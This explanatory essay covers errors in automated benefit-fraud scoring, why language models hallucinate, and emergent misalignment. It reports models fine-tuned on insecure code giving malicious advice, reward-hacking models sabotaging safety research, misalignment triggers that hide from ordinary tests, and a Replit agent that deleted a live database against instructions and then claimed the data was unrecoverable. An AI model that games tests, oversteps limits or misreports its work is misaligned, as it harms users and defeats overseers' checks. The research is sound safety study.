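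If two groups have the same *h* and *v* but different *b*, they must have different *f*, unless the program catches nobody or its flags are always right (*v* = 1), which makes *f* zero for everyone. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors had proved a similar result for scores. Unless prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, a score calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average for the guilty in both groups and the same average for the honest in both.

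### Amsterdam's choice of measure

Amsterdam's original model had exactly this conflict. Lighthouse Reports give its results for applicants with and without Dutch citizenship:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
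| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model on the first three measures, while Dutch applicants fared worse on the last because flags against them were more often mistaken. The figures imply that 47 percent of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60 percent of the others counted as worth investigating. Some of that difference may come from the caseworkers who made these judgments. If they judged non-Dutch applicants more severely, the data would show a gap like this even if the two groups did not really differ.

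The city decided to equalise the second measure, so that the burden of needless investigations would fall evenly on the two groups. Its engineers gave more weight in training to Western applicants who deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants who did not, and less weight to the rest. This brings the two groups' base rates closer together in the weighted data, so the model is less likely to learn to give one group higher scores. The reweighting largely worked in tests, but the gap in the last measure grew substantially.

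Lighthouse Reports goes further than the theorem when it calls such a trade-off mathematically guaranteed and concludes that reducing bias on one definition always increases it on another. The theorem rules out complete equality on every measure, but a more accurate model can still narrow every gap at once. A perfect model would flag 47 percent of the Dutch applicants and 60 percent of the others and make no mistakes. That would eliminate all three gaps in wrong flags and shrink the gap in the first measure from 18 points to 13.

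Internal tests of Smart Check had shown a 20 percent improvement in accuracy, according to the Pulitzer Center. That improvement disappeared in the pilot, in which the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model, and the bias reversed. The conflict between fairness measures can't explain the reversal, because it occurred on the one measure that the city had chosen. The city had equalised that measure in its tests, but the result did not carry over to new applicants.

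Chance may also have played a part. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men. The pilot's 22 percent excess of wrong flags among women would then mean that 98 women and 80 men were wrongly flagged, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If wrong flags were more common, chance would be a less likely explanation. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. He wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have settled the question but would have meant more needless investigations.

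The Participation Council, which represents the city's benefit recipients, had objected to the whole project, arguing that screening everybody with an algorithm was excessive when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. This base-rate argument is fairly strong. The benefits agency's program produces flags that multiply the odds by 18, and at a base rate of 3 percent those flags would be right about 36 percent of the time. However, Smart Check looked for serious errors as well as fraud, so the relevant base rate was probably higher than the council's figure.

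### Why a language model guesses

Suppose a claimant asks the agency's chatbot how much she may earn before she loses her benefit. If the chatbot gives a wrong figure as confidently as it would a right one, she may rely on it and end up accused of fraud. Such plausible falsehoods are called *hallucinations*, although InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) notes that not everyone agrees on what the word covers. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trace hallucinations to two stages of building a language model.

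In *pretraining*, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it will learn to produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the collection is true. Their proof turns the language model into a judge. Take a mixture of true statements from the text and randomly chosen errors, half of each, and count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/*E*, where *E* is the number of possible errors. Then

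share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (share of statements misjudged) − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of valid statements. For one person's birthday there are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so *V*/*E* is about half a percent. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration at the cut-off. Pretraining makes it small, because if the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, rescaling them would lower the loss. A model that misjudges 10 percent of statements will therefore produce errors about 20 percent of the time or more.

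The judge can't work out facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a rule that goes back to Alan Turing estimates that about 20 percent of the birthdays in fresh text of the same kind will be new to the model. A model that states birthdays as often as people do will have to make up the dates it hasn't seen. It could avoid these mistakes by always answering "I don't know", but then it would imitate the text poorly and its loss would be high.

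At this stage, software produces falsehoods from well-calibrated probabilities. A model that gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365 correctly reflects its lack of information about which date is right. The harm begins when the software picks one of those dates at random and prints it as a fact.

Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even guessing a birthday at random scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and its best guess on each of the others is right one time in four. It scores 70 with 30 wrong answers if it guesses, but only 60 with no wrong answers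 if it admits ignorance. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined grade this way.

If a test subtracts *L* points for a wrong answer, a guess earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* points on average, which is above zero only if *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 1, guessing raises the expected score only when *p* is above 50 percent, and the two strategies in the example score 40 and 60. With a penalty of 3, the threshold is 75 percent. This is the same rule as the benefits agency's, with *L* as the ratio of the two costs (*F*/*M*). Kalai and colleagues propose adding such penalties to the existing popular tests and stating them in the question.

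### Replies and newer evidence

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested the argument on four models and 4,326 factual questions. The study added a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The figures for wrong answers below are derived from the published scores.

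| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed a third to two thirds of the errors, or slightly more, but a company that ranked models by accuracy would reject it every time. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question, the safeguard improved the score at every penalty, and even with no penalty. With no penalty, however, the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained, so the result doesn't show that abstaining improves scores on an ordinary test.

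Telling the models the penalty also did not eliminate their overconfidence, and they still guessed too often. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question. Either training had made them prone to guessing or they misjudged how likely they were to be right. Better grading alone would not immediately fix that misjudgment.

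*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes the related criticism that the 2025 analysis names both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but doesn't separate them by experiment. The 2026 paper proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model knows about equally little in both cases, but an honest answer looks different.

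Others hold that changing the tests can't be enough. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and co-authors that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that grading amplifies a baseline of errors that would exist anyway. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. These claims are compatible, because a model that must answer everything will sometimes be wrong but can avoid those errors if it is allowed to decline. A more practical worry is that human raters, whose preferences shape later training, often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a company could correct all its tests and still train its models to bluff.

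Test results for current models suggest that abstention is achievable, but accuracy scores still don't reflect its value. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from October 2026, adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives nothing for declining. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68 percent, but a net score of 46, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and only 5 percent wrongly. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to only 4 percent of the questions it didn't get right, but it ranked outside the top three, which means it answered fewer than half of all the questions correctly.

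### Recalibration, abstention and human review

To *recalibrate* a program, the agency would check a random sample of recent claims, group them by score and replace each score with the share of claims in its group that proved fraudulent. If 9 of 100 claims with scores near 0.56 are fraudulent, 0.56 becomes 0.09. This corrects the probabilities but doesn't make the program better at ranking claims by risk, and the agency has to repeat it whenever the population changes. If the agency recalibrates separately for two groups of claimants, a score will mean the same in both, but their error rates will generally differ. Recalibration also doesn't stop an official from treating a correct 0.6 as proof of fraud.

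Abstention is worth the lost right answers when a wrong answer does real damage. In the 2026 experiment, the safeguard led GPT-5 to give 7 fewer right answers and 30 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so it was worth using if a wrong answer did at least a quarter as much harm as a right one did good. Developers can also train a model to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. But a claimant who gets "I don't know" from a chatbot still needs an answer, so abstention protects her only if the agency employs somebody who can give one.

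Human review of flagged cases is the most promising option. Suppose an investigator upholds 90 percent of the flags against guilty claimants and 5 percent of those against honest ones. Of the 5,850 people flagged, she would correctly judge 810 to be frauds and wrongly judge about 248 to be frauds. Her findings of fraud would be right 77 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the flags alone, but this is still below the threshold of 0.9.

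The calculation assumes that the investigator's mistakes are independent of the program's. If she looks at the same averaged wages, she will tend to make the same mistake, and her review adds little. Michigan's figures fit this explanation. Investigators had handled the second group of cases, and the final review still reversed 44 percent of those findings. The rate for the first group was 85 percent, which suggests that the investigators helped, although the agency may have sent them different kinds of cases. In the batch of investigator-handled cases re-examined by May 2017, averaged wages accounted for 72 percent of the reversals. Those claimants needed a reviewer with a weekly record of their wages, which employers were often slow to supply.

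Reviewers have biases too. Amsterdam found in tests that its caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and the city went back to relying on them when it stopped the pilot. People also tend to check an automated system less as they come to trust it.

An appeal brings in new facts, so it can catch mistakes that the program and the investigator share. In the year to September 2016, judges reversed or modified 41 percent of all the Michigan agency's decisions that came before them. But appeals had resolved only 4,955 of the 67,739 fraud cases from the MiDAS period, about 7 percent. The state's Auditor General found in 2016 that the agency needed to explain better to people why it had accused them of fraud. Claimants who don't know why they were accused can't easily bring the evidence, such as a payslip, that would clear them.

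## Flawed code that AI systems learn from and write

Suppose the benefits agency wants an assistant that writes programs in its house style. It takes a commercial language model and trains it further on 6,000 pieces of code from its archive, many of which have security holes. An ordinary program that reuses this code inherits only the holes, but a language model may learn a more general lesson from it. If the agency also lets the model answer claimants' questions, the harm can then appear in conversations unrelated to programming. The model will also write the agency's next programs, which will contain its mistakes.

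### Harmful answers from insecure code

A *vulnerability* is a defect that an attacker can exploit. For example, a program might look up a claimant by taking whatever she types and pasting it into a database command. This works as long as people type names. If an attacker types a name followed by a second command, the database may run that command too and return everyone's files.

Jan Betley and co-authors *fine-tuned* language models on code with such defects, which means they gave finished models some further training on a small set of data. They first reported the experiment in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in 2026. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they collected 6,000 examples, each pairing a request such as "Write a function that copies a file" with an answer that contained a vulnerability. Nothing in the examples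 indicated that the code was insecure.

The fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. When a researcher wrote that she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins laced with antifreeze. It gave answers of this kind 20 percent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 percent on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the extra training almost never did. Training in one narrow kind of bad behaviour had produced harmful behaviour in unrelated areas, an effect Betley and co-authors called *emergent misalignment*.

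The effect varied a good deal between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave malicious answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the researchers asked it for code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model built for programming.

Two control experiments narrow down the cause. In one, the researchers fine-tuned models on the same requests with secure answers. The models stayed harmless, so further training on code was not enough to cause the malicious behavior. In the other, the answers were as insecure as before, but the user asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. These models also gave almost no malicious answers to the ordinary questions, so the insecure code did damage only when the user had not asked for it. Adding a vulnerability to a stranger's program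 unasked is careless or hostile, while writing a bad example for a class is neither, and the models apparently learned that difference.

The experiment shows what can happen, but not how often it happens by accident. All 6,000 answers were insecure, whereas an archive of ordinary code would contain plenty of sound work. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect and also tried data that people had produced naturally. That data led to broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was slightly misaligned already.

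### From cheating on tests to sabotage

A model can also learn bad habits from code it writes itself. In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of models that had learned reward hacking, which means scoring well in ways their developers did not intend. The company gave the models information about how to cheat and used reinforcement learning to train them on coding tasks from its real training process, where a program could pass the tests without solving the problem. Once the models had learned to cheat, they began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and sabotage AI safety research, although the training rewarded none of this.

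Anthropic then gave the models ordinary safety training, based on conversations. Misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled conversations. But Dubiński, Betley and colleagues point out in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that up to 70 percent of the misbehaviour remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. A model that had misbehaved in 30 of 100 such tests before the safety training could still misbehave in 21 afterwards.

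Outside researchers have repeated parts of this with mixed results. The clearest confirmation is *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), which trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that an honest solution would fail. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so nearly all the time. Jose and Stastny measured misalignment with a score that combined ten measures. One of them placed the model in a trading firm where it could expand its own role by fabricating a rule violation and blaming a colleague. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but not in runs where the model never learned to.

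Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, also got models to cheat, but misalignment was rare and their margins of error were wide. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports the result its title describes. When OpenAI's team studied reward hacking on real coding tasks, it found more deception and more sabotage of oversight but no broad misalignment. The studies used different models and tasks, so it is hard to say which difference matters. Cheating does sometimes lead to worse behaviour, but a developer can't reliably predict whether it will.

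Models can learn the cheating itself from very little bad material. *Countdown-Code* reports that models picked up reward hacking when only 1 percent of their fine-tuning examples contained it, and that the behavior returned during later reinforcement learning. In the agency's archive of 6,000 pieces of code, 1 percent would be 60 pieces.

### Why bad code might make a model malicious

OpenAI's team explains the effect with *personas*, the characters that a language model learns to imitate from its original training text. On this explanation, some of those characters are villains, and fine-tuning on insecure code strengthens them. To test this, Wang and colleagues split the internal activity of GPT-4o into about two million components and looked for those that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. One of these was typical of toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original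 model give malicious answers, and weakening it made such answers rarer in the fine-tuned models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such components and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that removing the persona component from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding the component to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 percent.

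A rival account explains the misalignment without assuming that the model is playing a villain. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each question was from the fine-tuning data. They compared the list of numbers by which the original model represents the question with the average list for the data, and defined the distance as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For lists of two numbers, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are 0.2 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1 apart. Across 12 combinations of model and data, the correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more malicious answers. Models that were simply told to play a villain showed no such pattern. Changing the format of the data but not its content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment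 by about half.

The two accounts partly explain different things. Distance predicts where the harmful answers will appear, but it doesn't explain why they are malicious, when a model that had learned to write bad code would be expected to give answers that are merely wrong. The persona account is better supported on that point, because researchers changed the component and saw the behaviour change. The findings also conflict directly, and nobody has reconciled them. The study of the persona component found the same component behind the harmful behaviour produced by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Li and colleagues found that the directions they extracted from models trained on bad medical advice and on insecure code had almost nothing in common, and that removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made that model worse.

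*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the misalignment to the erosion of safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues got the same effect in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) is more sceptical. Its models did become misaligned, and a few good examples seemed to cure them at once, but the cure depended largely on the length of the responses in the data. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. This is more a reason to distrust claims of a permanent cure than to doubt that the effect exists.

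This resembles the correlation errors in medical models. In language models' training text, people who cheat or plant security holes are often bad in other ways. A model that relies on this association can apply it in unrelated conversations, such as one about somebody's marriage.

### Permission to cheat

If a model turns malicious because unrequested cheating implies a bad character, requesting the cheating should help. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a line to the training instructions saying that the shortcut is acceptable, then leave it out when the model goes into use. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in four settings that models trained this way picked up less of the unwanted behaviour and kept most of the skills they were supposed to learn. A companion paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), reported similar results from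 a single added line.

In Anthropic's study, giving models permission to cheat reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and the company has begun using the method to train Claude. Jose and Stastny confirmed the benefit on Llama models, which kept cheating but scored about as low on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. The UK institute's replication found no measurable benefit, but there was so little misalignment to begin with that it could hardly have detected one.

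Permitting a model to cheat therefore limits the effects of cheating but doesn't stop it. Developers who can close the loopholes should do that first. Llama trained on a version of the same tasks without the loopholes had no way to cheat and did not become misaligned.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weak tests. The model's answers then described reward hacking favorably, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. How a model describes cheating is apparently a poor guide to how learning to cheat will affect it.

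### Bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss

Dubiński and colleagues tested three remedies and found that each could hide the problem. The simplest was to dilute the insecure code with harmless conversation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of the two and asked it the usual questions. Fewer than 0.4 percent of the answers were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. Then they asked the same questions but told the models to format their answers as Python code, which made the prompts look more like the insecure examples. This time, 22.3 percent of the answers were misaligned in models trained on 20 percent insecure code, and 25 percent in those trained on 90 percent.

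Further training on good data worked better but did not remove all the misalignment. After training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a model previously trained on insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41 percent of the time when the prompt resembled code. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to remove the misalignment entirely, but they tested with ordinary questions.

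The control with the computer security class also looks less reassuring now. GPT-4.1 trained on that data passed the usual test, but it gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. Inoculation prompting had the same weakness, because the line that had granted permission could bring the behaviour back, as could harmless lines of a similar form, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

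Suppose one in every 1,000 questions to the agency's chatbot resembles the bad training data, and 22 percent of the answers to those questions are harmful. A test with 800 typical questions has about a one in six chance of producing at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.99978⁸⁰⁰). If claimants ask a million questions a year, about 220 of the answers will be harmful. Testers could look for the trigger directly only if they knew which training data was bad, and then they could have removed that data.

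These were small fine-tuning experiments, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test training by trial and reward, which is where Anthropic uses permission. But they found that two features of such training help. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers instead of another model's, the original permission line brought back misalignment in 11.6 percent of answers, down from 21.6 percent. Including written reasoning in the training data cut the figure for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes keeping a small set of clean examples and using them to show the model that it should behave well in many different contexts, which substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour in its tests. These remedies are worth using, but good behaviour on ordinary questions doesn't establish that they have worked.

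### How good is code written by AI?

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is self-reported and doesn't measure how much of that code people checked or rewrote.

Most of the alarming numbers about flawed AI-written code have no human comparison. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) cites an early finding that roughly 40 percent of the programs GitHub's assistant Copilot wrote in situations where security mattered were vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45 percent of AI code samples failed, with no improvement in newer and larger models. Without knowing how human programmers would have done on the same tasks, nobody can tell from these figures whether using a model to write code makes software worse.

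Two large studies from 2026 compare AI-written code with human-written code, and they disagree. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) took functions that people had written for open-source projects and had AI models write new versions from the descriptions alone, which gave 787,562 pairs. The AI versions were about half as long. In Python and Java, automatic checkers found more security problems in the AI versions, and more serious ones. In C, where programmers manage the computer's memory by hand, the human code had more of the serious problems.

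Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, looked instead at code that developers had accepted into real projects and marked in a comment as AI-written. They compared it with older human code from the same projects:

| Alerts from an automatic checker, per 1,000 lines | AI code | Human code |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10.04 | 13.56 |
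| High-risk alerts | 0.514 | 0.52 |

AI code had fewer alerts overall and about as many serious ones. Serious alerts were more common in AI code in C but less common in Python and Java, which is also the reverse of the pattern across languages that Improta and colleagues found.

The studies probably disagree in part because Improta and colleagues measured the code that models write, while Mao and colleagues measured what was left after a developer had chosen, corrected and tested it. The studies also used different checkers, and developers who label their AI code may be more careful than those who don't. About half of the alerts in human code, and 45 percent of those in AI code, concerned code that was unused or had no effect. Without these alerts, the overall advantage of AI code in the table shrinks from 26 percent to roughly 16.

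Mao and colleagues also tracked the code after developers had accepted it. The AI code differed little in the first week, but over 90 days it needed more changes and took longer to stabilize.

Even if AI-generated code is as good per line as human code, a team that uses AI to write much more code will have more flaws in total. A team that used to write 100,000 lines a year would have had about 52 high-risk alerts at the human rate. If AI lets it write 300,000 lines, it will have about 154. *Securing AI-Generated Code* describes how developers tend to trust generated code too much and skip the review. *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) cites an older experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one and were more likely to think it was secure. User studies on this question partly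 conflict, however.

Newer models still write flawed code. Improta and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8, which came out after their main study, 600 tasks from a collection that had caused trouble for earlier programmers, human or AI. Their checkers found defects in about two thirds of its programs and security problems in about one third. Those rates would be lower on everyday work, because the researchers chose difficult tasks.

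### A deleted database

Coding agents can also do damage without writing a faulty program. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the software company Replit. By his account, he had told it to make no more changes without his permission. The agent nevertheless deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him that he could not get the data back, but he recovered it by returning to an earlier version.

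The command that deleted the database worked as designed, so no test of the code would have found a fault. Lemkin's instruction was the only thing protecting the data, and the agent did not follow it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began to separate development databases from live ones, which protects the live data even if an agent does not follow its instructions.

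### Models that find and repair defects

AI also finds mistakes that people miss. In the audit of the CLEVER benchmark, AI agents found faults in 80 of 161 specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. An earlier automatic check had flagged 18. In Gomez's experiment, 99.4 percent of the models' reports identified a real fault. Faults were common in both cases, though. An agent that searches mostly sound code has many more chances to raise a false alarm, for the same reason that most people the agency flags for fraud are honest.

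It is harder to establish how much flawed code AI repairs. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches published security fixes for the work of coding agents and warns that a project's use of an agent does not prove that the agent wrote a particular fix. Counting every fix in such projects as AI's would exaggerate its contribution.

A second model can review the first one's work, but models can also pick up bad habits from each other's code. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave coding models ten programs written by another model that had learned to cheat on tests, and then set them new tasks. The models only read the code and had no further training. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 84.9 percent of its own programs, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4 percent and GPT-5.5 in 0.4 percent. Fewer cheats got through when the researchers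 added a review by the same model or a separate one, but separate reviewers also rejected some honest solutions.

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) raises the same concern about security holes. An agent reads the existing code before adding to it, so it can copy any hole there into the code it writes. Fixing a hole is therefore worth more than it used to be, since the fix may also prevent copies.

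### When the programmer is a model

Suppose the agency asks a model for a program that calculates claimants' weekly wages from their employers' reports, and the program it writes spreads each quarter's pay evenly over 13 weeks, as Michigan's agency did. The software standard treats an error as a human action, but no person made the mistake that caused this fault.

If the request left open how to treat irregular work, the agency made a specification error, and a human programmer might well have done the same thing with it. If the request demanded actual weekly figures and the model averaged anyway, the agency has an implementation error. The company that built the model would see a correlation error in the same line of code, because its model followed a pattern that is common in published programs and wrong for this one. The agency can correct the line. Only the company can correct the habit,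 and until it does, the agency's next program may contain the same fault. (Who should answer for the harm is a separate question.)

Mistakes by a model are also less independent than mistakes by people. Suppose 100 agencies each need this program, and each programmer has a 2 percent chance of averaging the wages. If the programmers are all people working separately, about two agencies will have the fault, and the chance that ten or more will is less than one in 20,000. If the agencies all use one model that always responds to the request the same way, there is a 2 percent chance that all 100 have it. Real models vary their answers, so the actual risk is somewhere between these two cases, but Improta and colleagues found AI code more repetitive than human code. A shared fault is easier to repair once found, because the same correction works everywhere. Until then, it can harm claimants in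 100 places at once, and the agencies can't discover it by comparing their results.

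## What the catalogues of AI failures record

If 100 agencies run benefits software with the same fault, a public catalogue of AI failures may list one incident, a hundred or none, depending on whether anybody notices the fault, whether a newspaper reports it and how the catalogue's editors count incidents. Cases like Michigan's and Amsterdam's show how bad code causes harm, but not what share of the harm from AI it causes. Estimating that share requires collecting failures without choosing them to make a point, then sorting them by cause.

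### What gets in

The AI Incident Database is a nonprofit project that opened in November 2020. Hoffmann calls it the most comprehensive collection so far. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues explain its rules in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The editors accept any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system may have played a part, if at least one published report describes it. Near harm includes Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The editors record dangers that have not yet led to an event separately, as "issues".

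The database had more than 1,200 incidents in October 2025. On 21 September 2026 the newest entry on its home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was number 1697, which is a running number and not an official total. Part of the growth comes from older events that the editors add. One of the five entries on the page that day concerned a Kansas police officer accused of using licence-plate cameras to track his estranged wife. Local television had reported his arrest in October 2022.

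The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that uses different methods to index similar public reports. The OECD counts an event as an incident only if it harms people, rights, property or the environment, and calls a danger that has not yet done harm a "hazard". The AI Incident Database plans to adopt that word for what it calls "issues".

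Other collections are narrower. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compiled *Specification gaming examples in AI* from several older lists and asked readers to submit more through a form. Many of the classic examples, such as the racing boat that circled for points, come from experiments that hurt nobody. In another example that Rogero mentions, a simulated body exploited a bug in the simulator to scoot along horizontally instead of learning to walk. A list like this is good evidence that many kinds of system can game their objectives, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because nobody submits the runs in which a system did what its makers wanted.

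Roman Yampolskiy compiled a short timeline of AI failures and used it to forecast more frequent and more serious ones. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor count fewer than 20 cases in the 2016 version. The 2018 version has several dozen.

The MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks rather than events, and sorts them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. A risk can be listed even if it has never harmed anyone, so the number of entries under a heading doesn't measure how often that kind of harm occurs. The AI Incident Database also uses MIT's headings to label its entries, which makes the two easy to confuse.

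### One chatbot under six sets of labels

Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours because it was posting racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Tay learned from the people who talked to it, and some of them had set out to teach it abuse. Several classifications use Tay as an example, so it is convenient for comparing them.

The oldest catalogue comes from Peter Neumann's *Computer-Related Risks* (1994). *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reproduces its ten sources of trouble, which include mistaken requirements, design flaws, program bugs, faulty upgrades, operator mistakes, wilful misuse and acts of God. None of the ten covers misleading patterns that a system learns from data. Scott and Yampolskiy wanted to focus less on hardware and more on software, so they instead rate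 each failure on four scales: who suffers and how, how far anyone intended the failure, how hard it would have been to prevent, and when in development the problem entered.

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a joint work from Microsoft and Harvard, divides failures by whether an adversary caused them. It lists 11 kinds of attack and six kinds of unintended failure, including reward hacking, distribution shift and a lack of testing in realistic conditions.

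The AI Incident Database has several sets of labels. A program assigns the MIT labels. An older set from CSET, Hoffmann's research centre, divides problems into specification (the system did not behave as its designers intended), robustness (its surroundings or inputs made it unsafe) and assurance (people could not monitor or control it). A third set, by Pittaras and McGregor, covers a system's goals, its methods and its technical failures.

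The table combines the published ratings of Tay, including those in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 6*. The entries for Neumann's list and for goals, methods and failures are natural readings of those schemes, not official labels.

| Classification | Tay |
|---|---|
| Neumann | Mistaken requirements, and wilful misuse |
| Scott and Yampolskiy | Accidental; preventable with some difficulty; introduced at the concept or design stage |
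| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Intentional: a poisoning attack, which contaminates what a system learns from |
| Database, older CSET labels | Specification, robustness and assurance |
| Database, MIT labels | Unintentional |
| Database, goals, methods and failures | Goal: chatbot; likely failure: unsafe exposure to the public |

So two schemes published in the same year classify Tay differently, one as an accident and the other as an attack. Slides about the database, published by NIST, also list Tay under security incidents, although the database's own MIT label for it is "unintentional". The conflict is mostly about whose intention counts, because Microsoft meant no harm but some of the users did.

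Siva Kumar and colleagues note that Tay's attackers needed no special access and sent messages just as any user would. Microsoft could not control what Twitter users said, but it could have stopped Tay from learning from whatever they told it. Tay's failure therefore involved a specification error as well as an attack, and calling it only an attack leaves out the part Microsoft could have fixed.

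The rating "accidental" is doubtful too. Scott and Yampolskiy use it for failures that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and "negligent" for those that somebody could have. It seems foreseeable that a chatbot would learn abuse from the public on Twitter. Scott and Yampolskiy admit that some of their ratings are subjective. They could also have recorded the users' part in the failure, as they did for the stock-market crash of May 2010, which they rate as both accidental and malicious.

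### Causes that outsiders have to guess

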